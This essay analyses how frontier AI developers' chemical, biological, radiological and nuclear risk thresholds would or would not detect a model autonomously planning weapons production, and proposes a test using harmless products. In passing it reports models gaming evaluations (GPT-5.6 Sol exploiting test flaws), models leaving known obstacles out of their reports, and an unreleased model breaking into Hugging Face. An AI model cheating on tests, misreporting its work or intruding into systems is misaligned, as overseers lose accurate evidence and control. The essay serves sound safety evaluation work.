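Of the five developers, only Meta mentions scaling up production, the step from laboratory to factory at which Aum's chemists failed. Its scenario for this step concerns highly skilled groups with ample resources. For less skilled groups, Meta's previous framework had a scenario in which small cells could consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures, which is close to what the Active Site trial measured. Version 2 replaces that scenario with one in which a cell makes an otherwise weak attack more harmful.

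Meta also gives examples of the abilities that would make each scenario possible. For cyberattacks, these include planning, adapting and executing an entire intrusion campaign. For chemical and biological weapons, the examples are mostly knowledge, such as doctorate-level knowledge of a speciality, along with the use of biological design tools. A model could therefore become very good at coordinating a long production project without gaining any ability on Meta's published list. The full list may be longer, because Meta withholds details of the steps in each scenario while it decides how to balance openness with security.

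Google DeepMind has changed what it measures. Under version 2.0 of its framework, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped an attacker with few resources to follow scientific protocols, and so made a mass-casualty attack substantially easier. Version 3.0 refers instead to the additional expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. One way to write this is:

$$\text{additional harm} = (p_{\text{with}} \times h_{\text{with}}) - (p_{\text{without}} \times h_{\text{without}})$$

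Here $p$ is the chance that an attack succeeds and $h$ is the harm it would do. In principle this measure could capture autonomous planning, because the result is the same whether a person or a model made the plan. But the wording still describes help to an attacker, and someone would have to estimate both probabilities. Amazon's experts had trouble estimating the first one consistently even when given complete plans.

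### OpenAI's Critical level for biology

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the Critical level for biological and chemical weapons if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete "the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" of a biological threat without human intervention. The second condition applies to both new threats and ones that the law already regulates.

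This is the closest formal match to a model that makes a weapon by itself, but it describes a model that carries out the work as well as planning it. Suppose a model directed ten technicians who did everything it asked and made no decisions. The model would be planning autonomously, and OpenAI would surely rate it High, but on a literal reading the technicians' work would be human intervention. The model might therefore stay below Critical even though no person had planned anything.

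The second route also leaves out chemical weapons, although the category covers them. A model that ran a chemical process from start to finish would qualify only if the product was new and highly dangerous and the model could help an expert develop it. The omission is strange because chemical work depends less on hands-on skill and is probably easier to automate.

It's also unclear how much of the production chain "full" covers. OpenAI repeated the definition word for word in the top tier of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it announced in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations. Its example there was a model that autonomously executes a whole sequence of design, acquisition, production and deployment. That sequence covers more than the production chain, since it includes using the weapon. But "and/or" in the definition would allow a shorter cycle, in which people buy the inputs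 and the model does only the synthesis.

It is also unclear whether setting up the equipment counts as intervention. Even in Ginkgo's automated laboratory, people prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines. If loading a machine counts, hardly any existing laboratory could meet the definition. If it doesn't, a model might meet it in a laboratory where people still do most of the physical preparation. OpenAI would have to settle this before it could design a convincing test.

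The definition was probably still in force in early November 2026, though OpenAI may change it. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because it no longer suited the systems it was building. An unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model appeared to be near or above the Critical level for cyberattacks. The rewrite would not automatically change the separate governance framework, which contains the same definition.

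OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels on 30 October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI rated a new biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, High for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical. The model exceeded the indicative thresholds for High on three of four evaluations. OpenAI pointed out that these tests measure particular abilities and don't fully assess the harm a model could do.

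OpenAI did rate the same model Critical for cyberattacks. That level covers models that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human intervention, or that can devise and carry out a new attack when given only a high-level goal. The second condition describes autonomous planning more clearly than anything in the biological definition. It is also easier to test, because researchers can give a model a goal and a copy of a defended network and see whether the model gets in.

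### From CBRN-3 to CB-1

Anthropic's earlier policy had two weapons thresholds that covered all four CBRN types. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state that already had expert teams. The Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic assessed CBRN-3 in 2025 by comparing what an attacker could do with full access to the model with what the same attacker could do using the online resources of 2023. The assessment assumed the attacker had money and up to a year but no initial expertise.

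By April 2026 Anthropic was using CB-1 and CB-2 instead. *CB Threat Models*, a third party's notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives the definition of CB-1. It still refers to a person with an undergraduate degree, but covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the extremely specialised experts the team would otherwise need to design and deploy such a weapon.

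Neither new threshold covers radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic may have other ways of monitoring whether its models help with those, but the change matters because radiological weapons were the only type for which Amazon's study found material uplift. Two developers with similar models could therefore reach different verdicts simply because only one of them includes radiological weapons in its threshold.

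CB-2 is narrower than CBRN-4 in another way. CBRN-4's examples of substantial help included both novel design and speeding up a state's existing work. A model that helped a state make a known weapon much faster could have crossed CBRN-4, but it seems unlikely to cross CB-2.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. The model gave specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time, and it combined knowledge from different fields well. Yet Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk in this category "very low but not negligible", because a risk estimate takes account of safeguards and how many people would try to misuse the model, as well as what the model can do. For the weapons CB-1 covers, Anthropic's argument that the risk is low now depends mostly on its safeguards.

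Those safeguards had a serious gap. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters that block help with biological weapons, but they did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report on 14 August 2026. A company can therefore declare a threshold crossed and announce the matching protection, yet leave part of its use uncovered for 11 months. The gap is not evidence that any contractor sought help with a weapon.

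Outsiders learned of the gap because Anthropic reported it. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the disclosures moderately reassuring overall because many of them were voluntary. His view depended on the company not having left out the worst of what it knew.

### How Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released its next major model on 1 September 2026 in two versions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1 but concluded that it had not reached CB-2.

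Anthropic used two kinds of test. In the first, experts and non-experts played attackers using the model, and specialists judged how much it had contributed. In the second, the model worked on harmless scientific tasks that a program could score automatically. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the first kind. It found that the model lacked strategic judgement, did not produce ideas at an expert's level, and gave technical guidance with a confidence that did not reliably indicate whether the guidance was right.

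All three weaknesses would also hinder an autonomous planner. It would need strategic judgement to choose a production route and decide when to abandon it, and calibration to know which results to check, which the Claude model with the simulated vending machine failed to do. Anthropic's verdict on CB-2 is therefore also some evidence against autonomous production, though it is indirect because people led the work in these trials and the model never had to keep a project going by itself.

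It is also unclear how far the weaknesses extend beyond novel weapons. Inventing something requires expert-level ideas, but these matter much less for making something that others have made before. A toaster factory, for example, depends more on reliable scheduling, inspection and repair.

In one automated test, Mythos 5.1 had to model and design RNA sequences. It had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. People who did the task for comparison had up to two or three hours. Outside reviewers thought the token allowance was low. One million tokens of Fable 5.1 cost $50, while a specialist in the field might earn $150 to $250 an hour, and the reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources.

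Comparing resources by price is crude, since a model can read and write far more in two hours than a person can. But models often do better on hard problems with more tokens to reason with, and the scores on this task still had room to rise. Anthropic could show whether the limit mattered by publishing the model's score at several token limits. If the score stopped rising well before a million tokens, the limit did not affect the result.

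The reviewers, who had only the public evidence, agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably hadn't reached CB-2. Their agreement adds little independent support, because they relied on Anthropic's account of what its experts had found. They were more critical of the method, noting that the human trials may have involved fewer than ten experts and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. As far as they knew, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since late May.

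They also objected that Anthropic had reported no outside check of its chemical and biological findings, though it had let outsiders examine a near-final version for other risks, such as the model acting autonomously. Confidentiality may explain some of the difference, because details of a weapons trial could be dangerous to share. But SecureBio already works with developers on such tests, and an assessor with access to the private evidence could publish a verdict without revealing that evidence.

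### Why "not reached" can mean "not shown"

A small group of experts can miss an ability that others would find. Suppose a fraction $q$ of all suitable experts would conclude, after working with a model, that it could replace specialised expertise. If Anthropic picked $n$ of them at random, the chance that none would reach that conclusion is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1 - q)^n$$

With three experts, this chance stays above 5% until $q$ exceeds 63%. So even if all three were unimpressed, more than half of their colleagues might have disagreed. That 63% limit falls to 28% with nine experts and to about 10% with 30. Anthropic's experts gave detailed criticism, which contains much more information than a yes-or-no vote, but the calculation shows why the reviewers wanted Anthropic to recruit more people.

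Safety training can also make a model appear to know less than it does. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology version of OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, has the same trained parameters but refuses fewer questions. On one test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of questions and Rosalind refused 9.4%. With refusals counted as wrong answers, Astra scored 63.3% and Rosalind scored 78.3%, according to Infobae.

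OpenAI's indicative threshold for High on this test was 80%, so both raw scores fell short. OpenAI then calculated a second score for the biology version that counted refusals as correct, and this score was 85%, above the threshold. A developer has to choose between counting all refusals as correct, which probably overstates what the model knows, and counting them all as wrong, which understates it.

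Access to tools can change a result too. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra on another set of biology questions, and OpenAI later corrected the published score from 61.6% to 59.2%. Astra could search the web during the original test, but the comparison models could not. That difference is small, but a planner with laboratory instruments, a budget and weeks to work would differ far more from a model answering test questions.

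For these reasons, OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound. It also wrote that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score cannot establish that it has. A low score helps rule this out only if the test is easier than the real task and the model performs as well as it can. Failure on a short, harmless exercise would then be good evidence that the model couldn't manage the real task. It would not be evidence of this if the model failed because it ran out of tokens or refused to answer.

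OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reported that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires such monitoring, which uses roughly 20% more computing, when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning.

Whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold also depends on the burden of proof. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed one, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. If Anthropic applied that rule to CB-2, it would have to show that Mythos 5.1 could not replace specialised experts, which is much harder than reporting that a few experts had found it inadequate. The stricter rule can also keep models from legitimate scientists, some of whom cannot use GPT-Rosalind-6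 because OpenAI restricts it to organisations it has approved.

There is no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum advised developers to combine several kinds of evaluation, but found it unclear which combination would be sufficient. It also noted that words such as "significant" and "meaningful" leave developers to decide how much help is too much. Amazon's rule of a tenth of the scale is one of the few attempts to set a numerical limit.

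### Why most thresholds measure help to people

Developers have good reasons to measure uplift, since people who want weapons already exist and a trial can test how much a model helps them. An uplift threshold should also give early warning of autonomous planning, because a model able to direct a whole production chain should cross it long before anyone connects the model to a laboratory.

However, crossing a threshold serves as a warning only once. Anthropic says its models have crossed CB-1, and its next threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. If a later model could direct every step in making a known chemical or biological weapon, with people only following its instructions, it would be far more dangerous than one that answers a student's questions. But it would already be above CB-1 and might still be below CB-2. Neither threshold's wording would require Anthropic to announce the change.

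Anthropic might notice such a capability anyway. It publishes regular risk reports, in which it has assessed novel weapons separately from its other chemical and biological threat model. It has also tested how much of a task a model can do by itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that measured both how much the model helped novices and how well it automated work on acquiring a pathogen. The second kind of test is closer to the planning that obtaining materials requires. But a finding in such a test has fewer consequences if the company hasn't said in advance what result would make it act.

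OpenAI's second route to Critical partly fills this gap for biological weapons, but it would not help much if the model still needed people to do the physical work, which seems likely for some years. Most developers with an autonomy threshold apply it to something other than weapons, usually AI research. Microsoft, for example, lists CBRN weapons and advanced autonomy as separate risks. A model could make worrying progress on both and become able to combine them without any single threshold covering the combination.

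The wording used by G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, comes somewhat closer. Its biological threshold covers a model that enables a person with only introductory experience to develop a weapon, and G42 gives automating biological processes as one way this could happen. Automation therefore counts as a form of help, which avoids OpenAI's problem with the obedient technicians. But the threshold still describes a person whose ability the model raises, so it is a poor fit for a model pursuing its own goal.

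### Why conventional weapons are missing

None of the 12 policies in METR's comparison listed conventional weapons among the threats it covered. Meta doesn't discuss them directly, but it gives the clearest indication of why a developer might leave them out. It includes an outcome only if there is a plausible path to it, the harm would be catastrophic, nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI, and its effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

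Conventional weapons mostly fail the third test. Ukraine already builds millions of drones a year, and many armed groups make explosives without a language model. A model might still enable people to make such weapons who otherwise couldn't. Under Meta's wording, that could count as a new outcome because of who achieves it or how little it costs. Whether the outcome would also be catastrophic depends on how many weapons those people could make.

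Developers probably omit conventional weapons because they are trying to prevent rare attacks that could kill thousands or millions, and conventional weapons made in a small workshop are unlikely to kill that many. A threshold like OpenAI's wouldn't explain the omission. Its governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A conventional attack can easily kill more than 50 people, while Aum's sarin attacks killed fewer.

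That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it means the thresholds are least informative about the weapons that models could probably help produce soonest. Anthropic's drone tests measured part of that ability. To turn such measurements into a threshold, a company would have to decide how much ability is too much, given that the same software could also steer a delivery drone.

Some policies omit nuclear and radiological weapons, for different reasons. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) places them, along with long-range autonomy, in a category for further research, so they have no High or Critical level. OpenAI explained in its governance framework that much of the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, and that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. In its view, nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified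 setting.

This explanation is convincing for nuclear weapons and fits Iraq's experience. It is less convincing for radiological weapons, which OpenAI grouped with nuclear ones, because Amazon studied radiological weapons without classified information.

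## The capabilities a threshold would have to name

A threshold for autonomous planning would need a list of abilities and a way to observe each one. The existing cases failed at different points, and comparing those points shows what a planner would need.

### Where the cases broke down

| Case | Stages tested | Who supplied materials and hands | How feedback came | Where it failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
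| Amazon's written plans | All or some stages, on paper only | Nobody, since nobody carried out the plans | Expert grades, after the plans were finished | Expert-level instruction seldom led to a workable plan |
| Active Site trial | Separate laboratory tasks | Staff stocked the laboratory; novices did the work | Whatever the novice noticed and described | Novices followed wrong advice about what to combine |
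| Yemeni rocket cell | Software and one field test | The cell's members | Whatever the cell recorded and passed on | The test apparently failed, for an unknown reason |
| Anthropic's drone tests | One software component and its testing | A simulator | A full flight record after each launch | Camouflage, evasive targets and false navigation signals |
| Madden's Factorio run | All five stages, in a game | The game | Error messages and production counts | The model left some production systems unconnected |
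| Project Vend | Buying and selling finished goods | Suppliers, and people who filled the shelves | Sales, losses and complaints | Customers talked the model into selling at a loss |
| GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory | Improving one mixture | Ginkgo's staff and robots | Brightness readings from an instrument | Staff had to find the physical causes of inconsistent results |
| GPT-6 Astra in *Self-Building Labs* | Setting up equipment; one plate of crystals | People prepared the chemicals; robots handled them | Cameras and force sensors | Machines failed without reporting it; the model left assumptions unchecked |

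The only case that covers all five stages is a game that does not simulate defects such as brittle iron plates. In the cases that used real laboratory equipment, people had got most of the equipment working before the model started.

The kind of feedback the models received seems to explain the results better than the subject does. Opus 5 and GPT-5 made progress when a simulator or an instrument sent them a full record of each attempt. Models had much more trouble when the information came from a person who hadn't noticed the problem or a machine that had failed without reporting an error. This comparison is rough, because the models date from early 2025 to late 2026 and a newer one might not repeat an older one's mistakes.

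### Five abilities and the evidence for each

Models have already shown domain knowledge in written tests and in the advice that Amazon's experts graded. Using that knowledge at the right moment is harder for them. The models in LabBench often needed a hint to choose the next experiment.

Models have partly shown that they can stay coherent over long tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's Factorio run and GPT-5's six rounds of experiments both stayed coherent to the end, though Ginkgo's staff kept the second project going between rounds. Coherence also requires good judgement about which direction to take, and recent results on that are poor. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Choosing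 a production route is more like designing a test than fixing a bug, because a bad choice may not become apparent for weeks.

Models have also partly shown that they can notice and repair errors. Opus 5 could often improve its program after a miss, and GPT-5 spotted inconsistent results, but no published test has required a model to trace a defective physical product back through several stages. Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems in early 2026 still had difficulty reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long workflows.

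A model may also notice a problem and not mention it. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If an agent omits an obstacle from its report, the planner that delegated the task never learns of a failure it could have fixed.

Models have shown some ability to obtain inputs by buying standard goods and searching for suppliers. Their ability to order precision parts and get suppliers to correct faulty ones is untested. So is their ability to obtain legally restricted goods, which matters much more for most CBRN weapons.

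Models have shown some ability to direct machines, in laboratories where people had prepared the inputs. Their ability to direct people is almost untested. Claude could ask someone to fill a refrigerator, but no trial has given a model a group of workers who follow its instructions for weeks and make no decisions of their own. No one has tested all five abilities together in one physical project.

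### Why unnoticed failures matter so much

Some simple arithmetic shows how these abilities interact. Suppose a production chain has 20 steps, a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and every step has to work. The chance of a finished product is

$$0.8^{20} \approx 1.2\%$$

Now suppose the planner notices every failure and repeats the step once. A step fails only if both attempts fail, so

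$$1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.96^{20} \approx 44\%$$

If the planner notices only half of the failures, it can repeat only those steps:

$$0.8 + (0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8) = 0.88 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.88^{20} \approx 7.8\%$$

In this last case, detecting more failures would help the planner far more than extra retries would. Even unlimited retries would raise its chance of finishing to only about 9.5%, because it would still miss half of its failures. If it detected 90% of them, it would have a 32% chance with a single retry.

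The calculation assumes that the result of one attempt does not affect the chances of any other. This is not true of real projects. One brittle coil of wire can ruin several steps of making a toaster. A planner that has misunderstood the alloy will probably make the same mistake when it tries again. In Factorio, GPT-4o repeated a mistake 78 times in a row.

Success can also cluster in certain projects or steps. A model that averages 80% per step might complete every step in 80% of its projects and fail at everything in the rest, and so finish 80% of them. Or it might always succeed at the same 16 steps and always fail at the other four, and so never finish. An 80% average per step is therefore consistent with any completion rate from zero to 80%. METR has seen a mixture of these patterns in software. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly the length it could complete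 half the time, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the others. A developer has to test a model on whole chains to know how often it finishes them.

### What a time horizon measures

Time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure performance on long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

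A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent can keep running. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. This matters for production because much of the calendar time is spent waiting. Thomas Thwaites spent nine months on his toaster, but the planning that one person had to keep track of might have taken a few weeks.

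METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3 model a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and estimates that such horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, was near the limit of its tests because only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Even for the slightly weaker Claude Opus 4.6, plausible values ranged from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

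The next difficulty was cheating. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. METR's estimates of the model's horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted those runs, and it considered none of these figures reliable.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and rounded, so 40 hours is only an approximate task length for the best models of late 2026.

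The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

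### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

A production planner would need to succeed more often than half the time at most of its tasks, so it matters how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, with the minutes measured by how long a person would need. Its success then declines like a radioactive substance:

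$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/T_{50}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task and $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also predicts the 80% horizon:

$$T_{80} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \times T_{50} \approx 0.322 \times T_{50}$$

If Claude Mythos Preview had a constant failure rate, its 50% horizon of at least 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours 9 minutes. The measured value is 3 hours 6 minutes, so the prediction is at least 66% too high. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) gives 4 hours, which still makes the prediction more than a quarter too high. This is a weak test because both measurements are near the limit of what METR's tasks could show, but the model's 80% horizon does seem too short for a constant failure rate.

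Ord has since changed his mind for a similar reason. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis which found that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. That analysis adds a number, $k$, to the formula:

$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/T_{50})^{k}}$$

If $k$ is 1, the failure rate is constant. If $k$ is below 1, failures cluster near the beginning, so an agent does worse on short tasks and better on very long ones than the simple model predicts. Ord reported values of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. A value of about 0.7 fits the Mythos Preview figures if its 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours.

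OpenAI's internal data support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant over the length of a task, doubling the length would square the chance of success, giving 21% for the longer tasks. But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so the longer tasks may have been better suited to agents than the shorter ones.

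For long projects, the estimated chance of success depends heavily on the choice of formula. Suppose the planning for a production chain would take one person 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, and a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. With a constant failure rate, the model's chance of completing the planning is about 0.02%. With a $k$ of 0.6, it is about 4%, and 25 independent attempts would have roughly a two-in-three chance of producing at least one success. Neither percentage is reliable, because 500 hours is far longer than the tasks used to fit these curves, but a short time horizon doesn't prove that a model can't complete a long project.

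The curves are just as uncertain at high success rates. In the 20-step chain, each step would have to succeed almost 99% of the time for the whole chain to have an 80% chance of success. Ord compared two curves that fit METR's data about equally well and found that the 99% horizon was 20 times shorter on one than on the other.

### Why software tasks may mislead about physical work

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR has acknowledged: a program scores the results automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks punish mistakes. All four matter in a workshop, where a planner has to deal with workers and may be unable to replace a spoiled batch.

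Models also learn best from tasks whose answers a program can check, because developers train them by rewarding correct answers and automatic checking makes this easier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics and cautioned that progress may not have sped up where results are harder to verify. Production falls in between, because an instrument can check the width of a part at once, but it may take weeks to establish whether a finished article works reliably.

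METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. METR found similar exponential trends but different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has published a horizon for directing physical production.

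Real work at AI companies, which is still mostly software, already shows a large gap. Naam calculated that OpenAI's agents have an 80% horizon of only about 16 minutes on the company's own research tasks, after he adjusted for unclear instructions and broken tools. He found about nine minutes for Google's agents. OpenAI reported success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run its models, so a single horizon for "research" hides a lot of variation, and one for "production" would probably hide even more.

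### A candidate threshold

A threshold should rest on observing a model direct a production chain for a harmless product, since neither step-by-step success rates nor software horizons can establish whether it could direct one. *The LLM Mirage* makes a related proposal for weapons policy in general: judge AI systems by what they demonstrably do, using tests that assessors keep up to date, instead of by the computing power used to train them. For autonomous planning, a workable threshold might be that a model, given only a goal, a budget and workers who make no decisions, produces a working article of a kind for which it has no ready-made plan.

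An assessor would need to observe five things:

- The chain has at least 20 steps that depend on one another, and it runs from purchased materials to a tested product.
- The model chooses the production route and the suppliers, and at least one part has to be made to its specification.
- Workers carry out instructions and answer questions about what they see, but they never suggest a cause or a remedy.
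- Assessors secretly introduce several faults, such as a mislabelled batch, a part that is slightly too wide and a machine that stops without reporting it.
- Someone other than the model tests the finished article, so the model can't pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Under OpenAI's Critical level, a technician who only follows the model's instructions might count as human intervention. The rule about workers would settle this by letting people do all of the physical work as long as the model makes all of the decisions. A safety officer could still stop a dangerous instruction, and the assessor would record each time this happened. The model should also have access to specialised programs, since a real planner would. *The LLM Mirage* notes that Ukraine's military uses task-specific models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models.

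An experienced engineer should direct a second group of workers under the same rules, using only messages and photographs. If the engineer also failed, the model's failure would be weak evidence about its planning ability. The comparison would also show how much of the difficulty comes from directing people at a distance.

Deciding how often the model has to succeed is harder. A threshold of 50% per attempt could be too high, because an attacker who can make five independent attempts has an even chance of at least one success when the rate is only 13%. Ruling out a 13% rate takes many trials. If a model fails five times in a row, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 45%. An assessor would need about 22 straight failures to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 13%.

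Full trials would therefore be better at showing that a model has crossed the threshold than at showing that it hasn't. As an early warning, a developer could run cheaper exercises, such as planting faults in a simulated workshop and measuring what share the model finds. The arithmetic suggests that a rise in that share from 50% to 90% would be a serious change, even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

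### How the threshold should differ between weapons

The parcel-carrying drone would be a suitable test for conventional weapons, because the parts and the work are lawful and similar to those for a weapon. A small workshop can afford many attempts, so the test should require only a low success rate. One working drone adds little to what people can already make, so the test should continue until the model shows it can produce a consistent batch.

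A chemical version of the test should include the move from laboratory to factory, the step at which Aum's chemists failed. The model might direct the production of a harmless dye, first in a flask and then in a vessel a hundred times larger, while keeping the dye's purity within a set limit.

A test in biology would have to include workers with different levels of skill. If a model can direct trained technicians to produce a harmless protein but fails with novices, it would help an organisation that already has a laboratory much more than a small group without one. Success with novices would be strong evidence against the view that instructions can't replace hands-on experience. The novices in the Active Site trial would be a useful baseline.

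The workshop test is poorly suited to radiological weapons because so much depends on access to legally controlled material. Regulators and assessors could together test whether licensing checks hold up against requests written by a model, using a harmless product as a stand-in. Until then, graded written plans like Amazon's are probably the best available measure.

A small trial would be close to meaningless for nuclear weapons. *AI and Cheap Weapons* distinguishes weapons whose cost comes mainly from expertise from those, including nuclear weapons, that would require enormous industrial plant even if expertise were free. A sensible threshold would be based on how many years a model could save a state that already had the factories. Assessors could study that by comparing the model's decisions at each stage of a large civilian construction project with those of the project's managers.

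The same essay argues that Aum failed because it misunderstood its weapons, not because it lacked resources. Secrecy and poor management also held the cult back, so tests for the chemical and biological thresholds need to cover how well a model organises people and checks their reports, as well as its knowledge, which most developers' current thresholds concentrate on.

### How soon a model might pass

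People who expect planning ability soon point to the speed of AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation, published on 5 November 2026, in which METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi wrote that, by a naive extrapolation, AI systems will be able to develop their successors without people in less than a year. Such systems might quickly acquire whatever planning skill the models of 2026 lack.

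Anthropic had METR redact much of the evidence from the published version, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check some of the most important reasoning. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the improvement.

Naam's main objection is that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what agents do in real work. The original *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, projected that models would by now complete software tasks several months long. Naam estimates that it overstated the length of real tasks models can complete by a factor of more than 100. He adds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models can complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

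Defenders of the faster forecasts can reply that exponential growth soon closes even a hundredfold gap, and Naam acknowledges that this is only seven doublings, or about two years at the recent pace. The data are mixed on whether performance on real work is improving that fast. OpenAI's success rate on its four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% in seven months, but very reliable performance on ordinary tasks has improved much less.

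The 500-hour planning job shows how much the starting point matters. If a horizon of $h$ hours doubles every $d$ months, it reaches 500 hours after

$$d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{500}{h}\right) \text{ months}$$

| Starting point in late 2026 | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 500 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 hours, at 50% success | 3.6 months | End of 2027 |
| 8 hours, at 80% success, if the ratio for Mythos Preview still holds | 3.6 months | Autumn 2028 |
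| 16 minutes, at 80% success, Naam's figure for real work at OpenAI | 3.6 months | Early 2030 |
| The same 16 minutes | 6 months (an invented, slower pace) | Early 2032 |

These dates are extrapolations for work on a computer, not forecasts of weapons production. Measuring the horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 would move the date by only about four months at the faster pace, while a change in the doubling time would matter much more.

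Nobody seems to have published a forecast for a model directing a whole weapons production chain, and forecasts of related abilities have erred in both directions. In 2026, models reached the multi-day software tasks that Bengio and colleagues had projected for 2030, but forecasters overestimated how well novices would do in the Active Site trial. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

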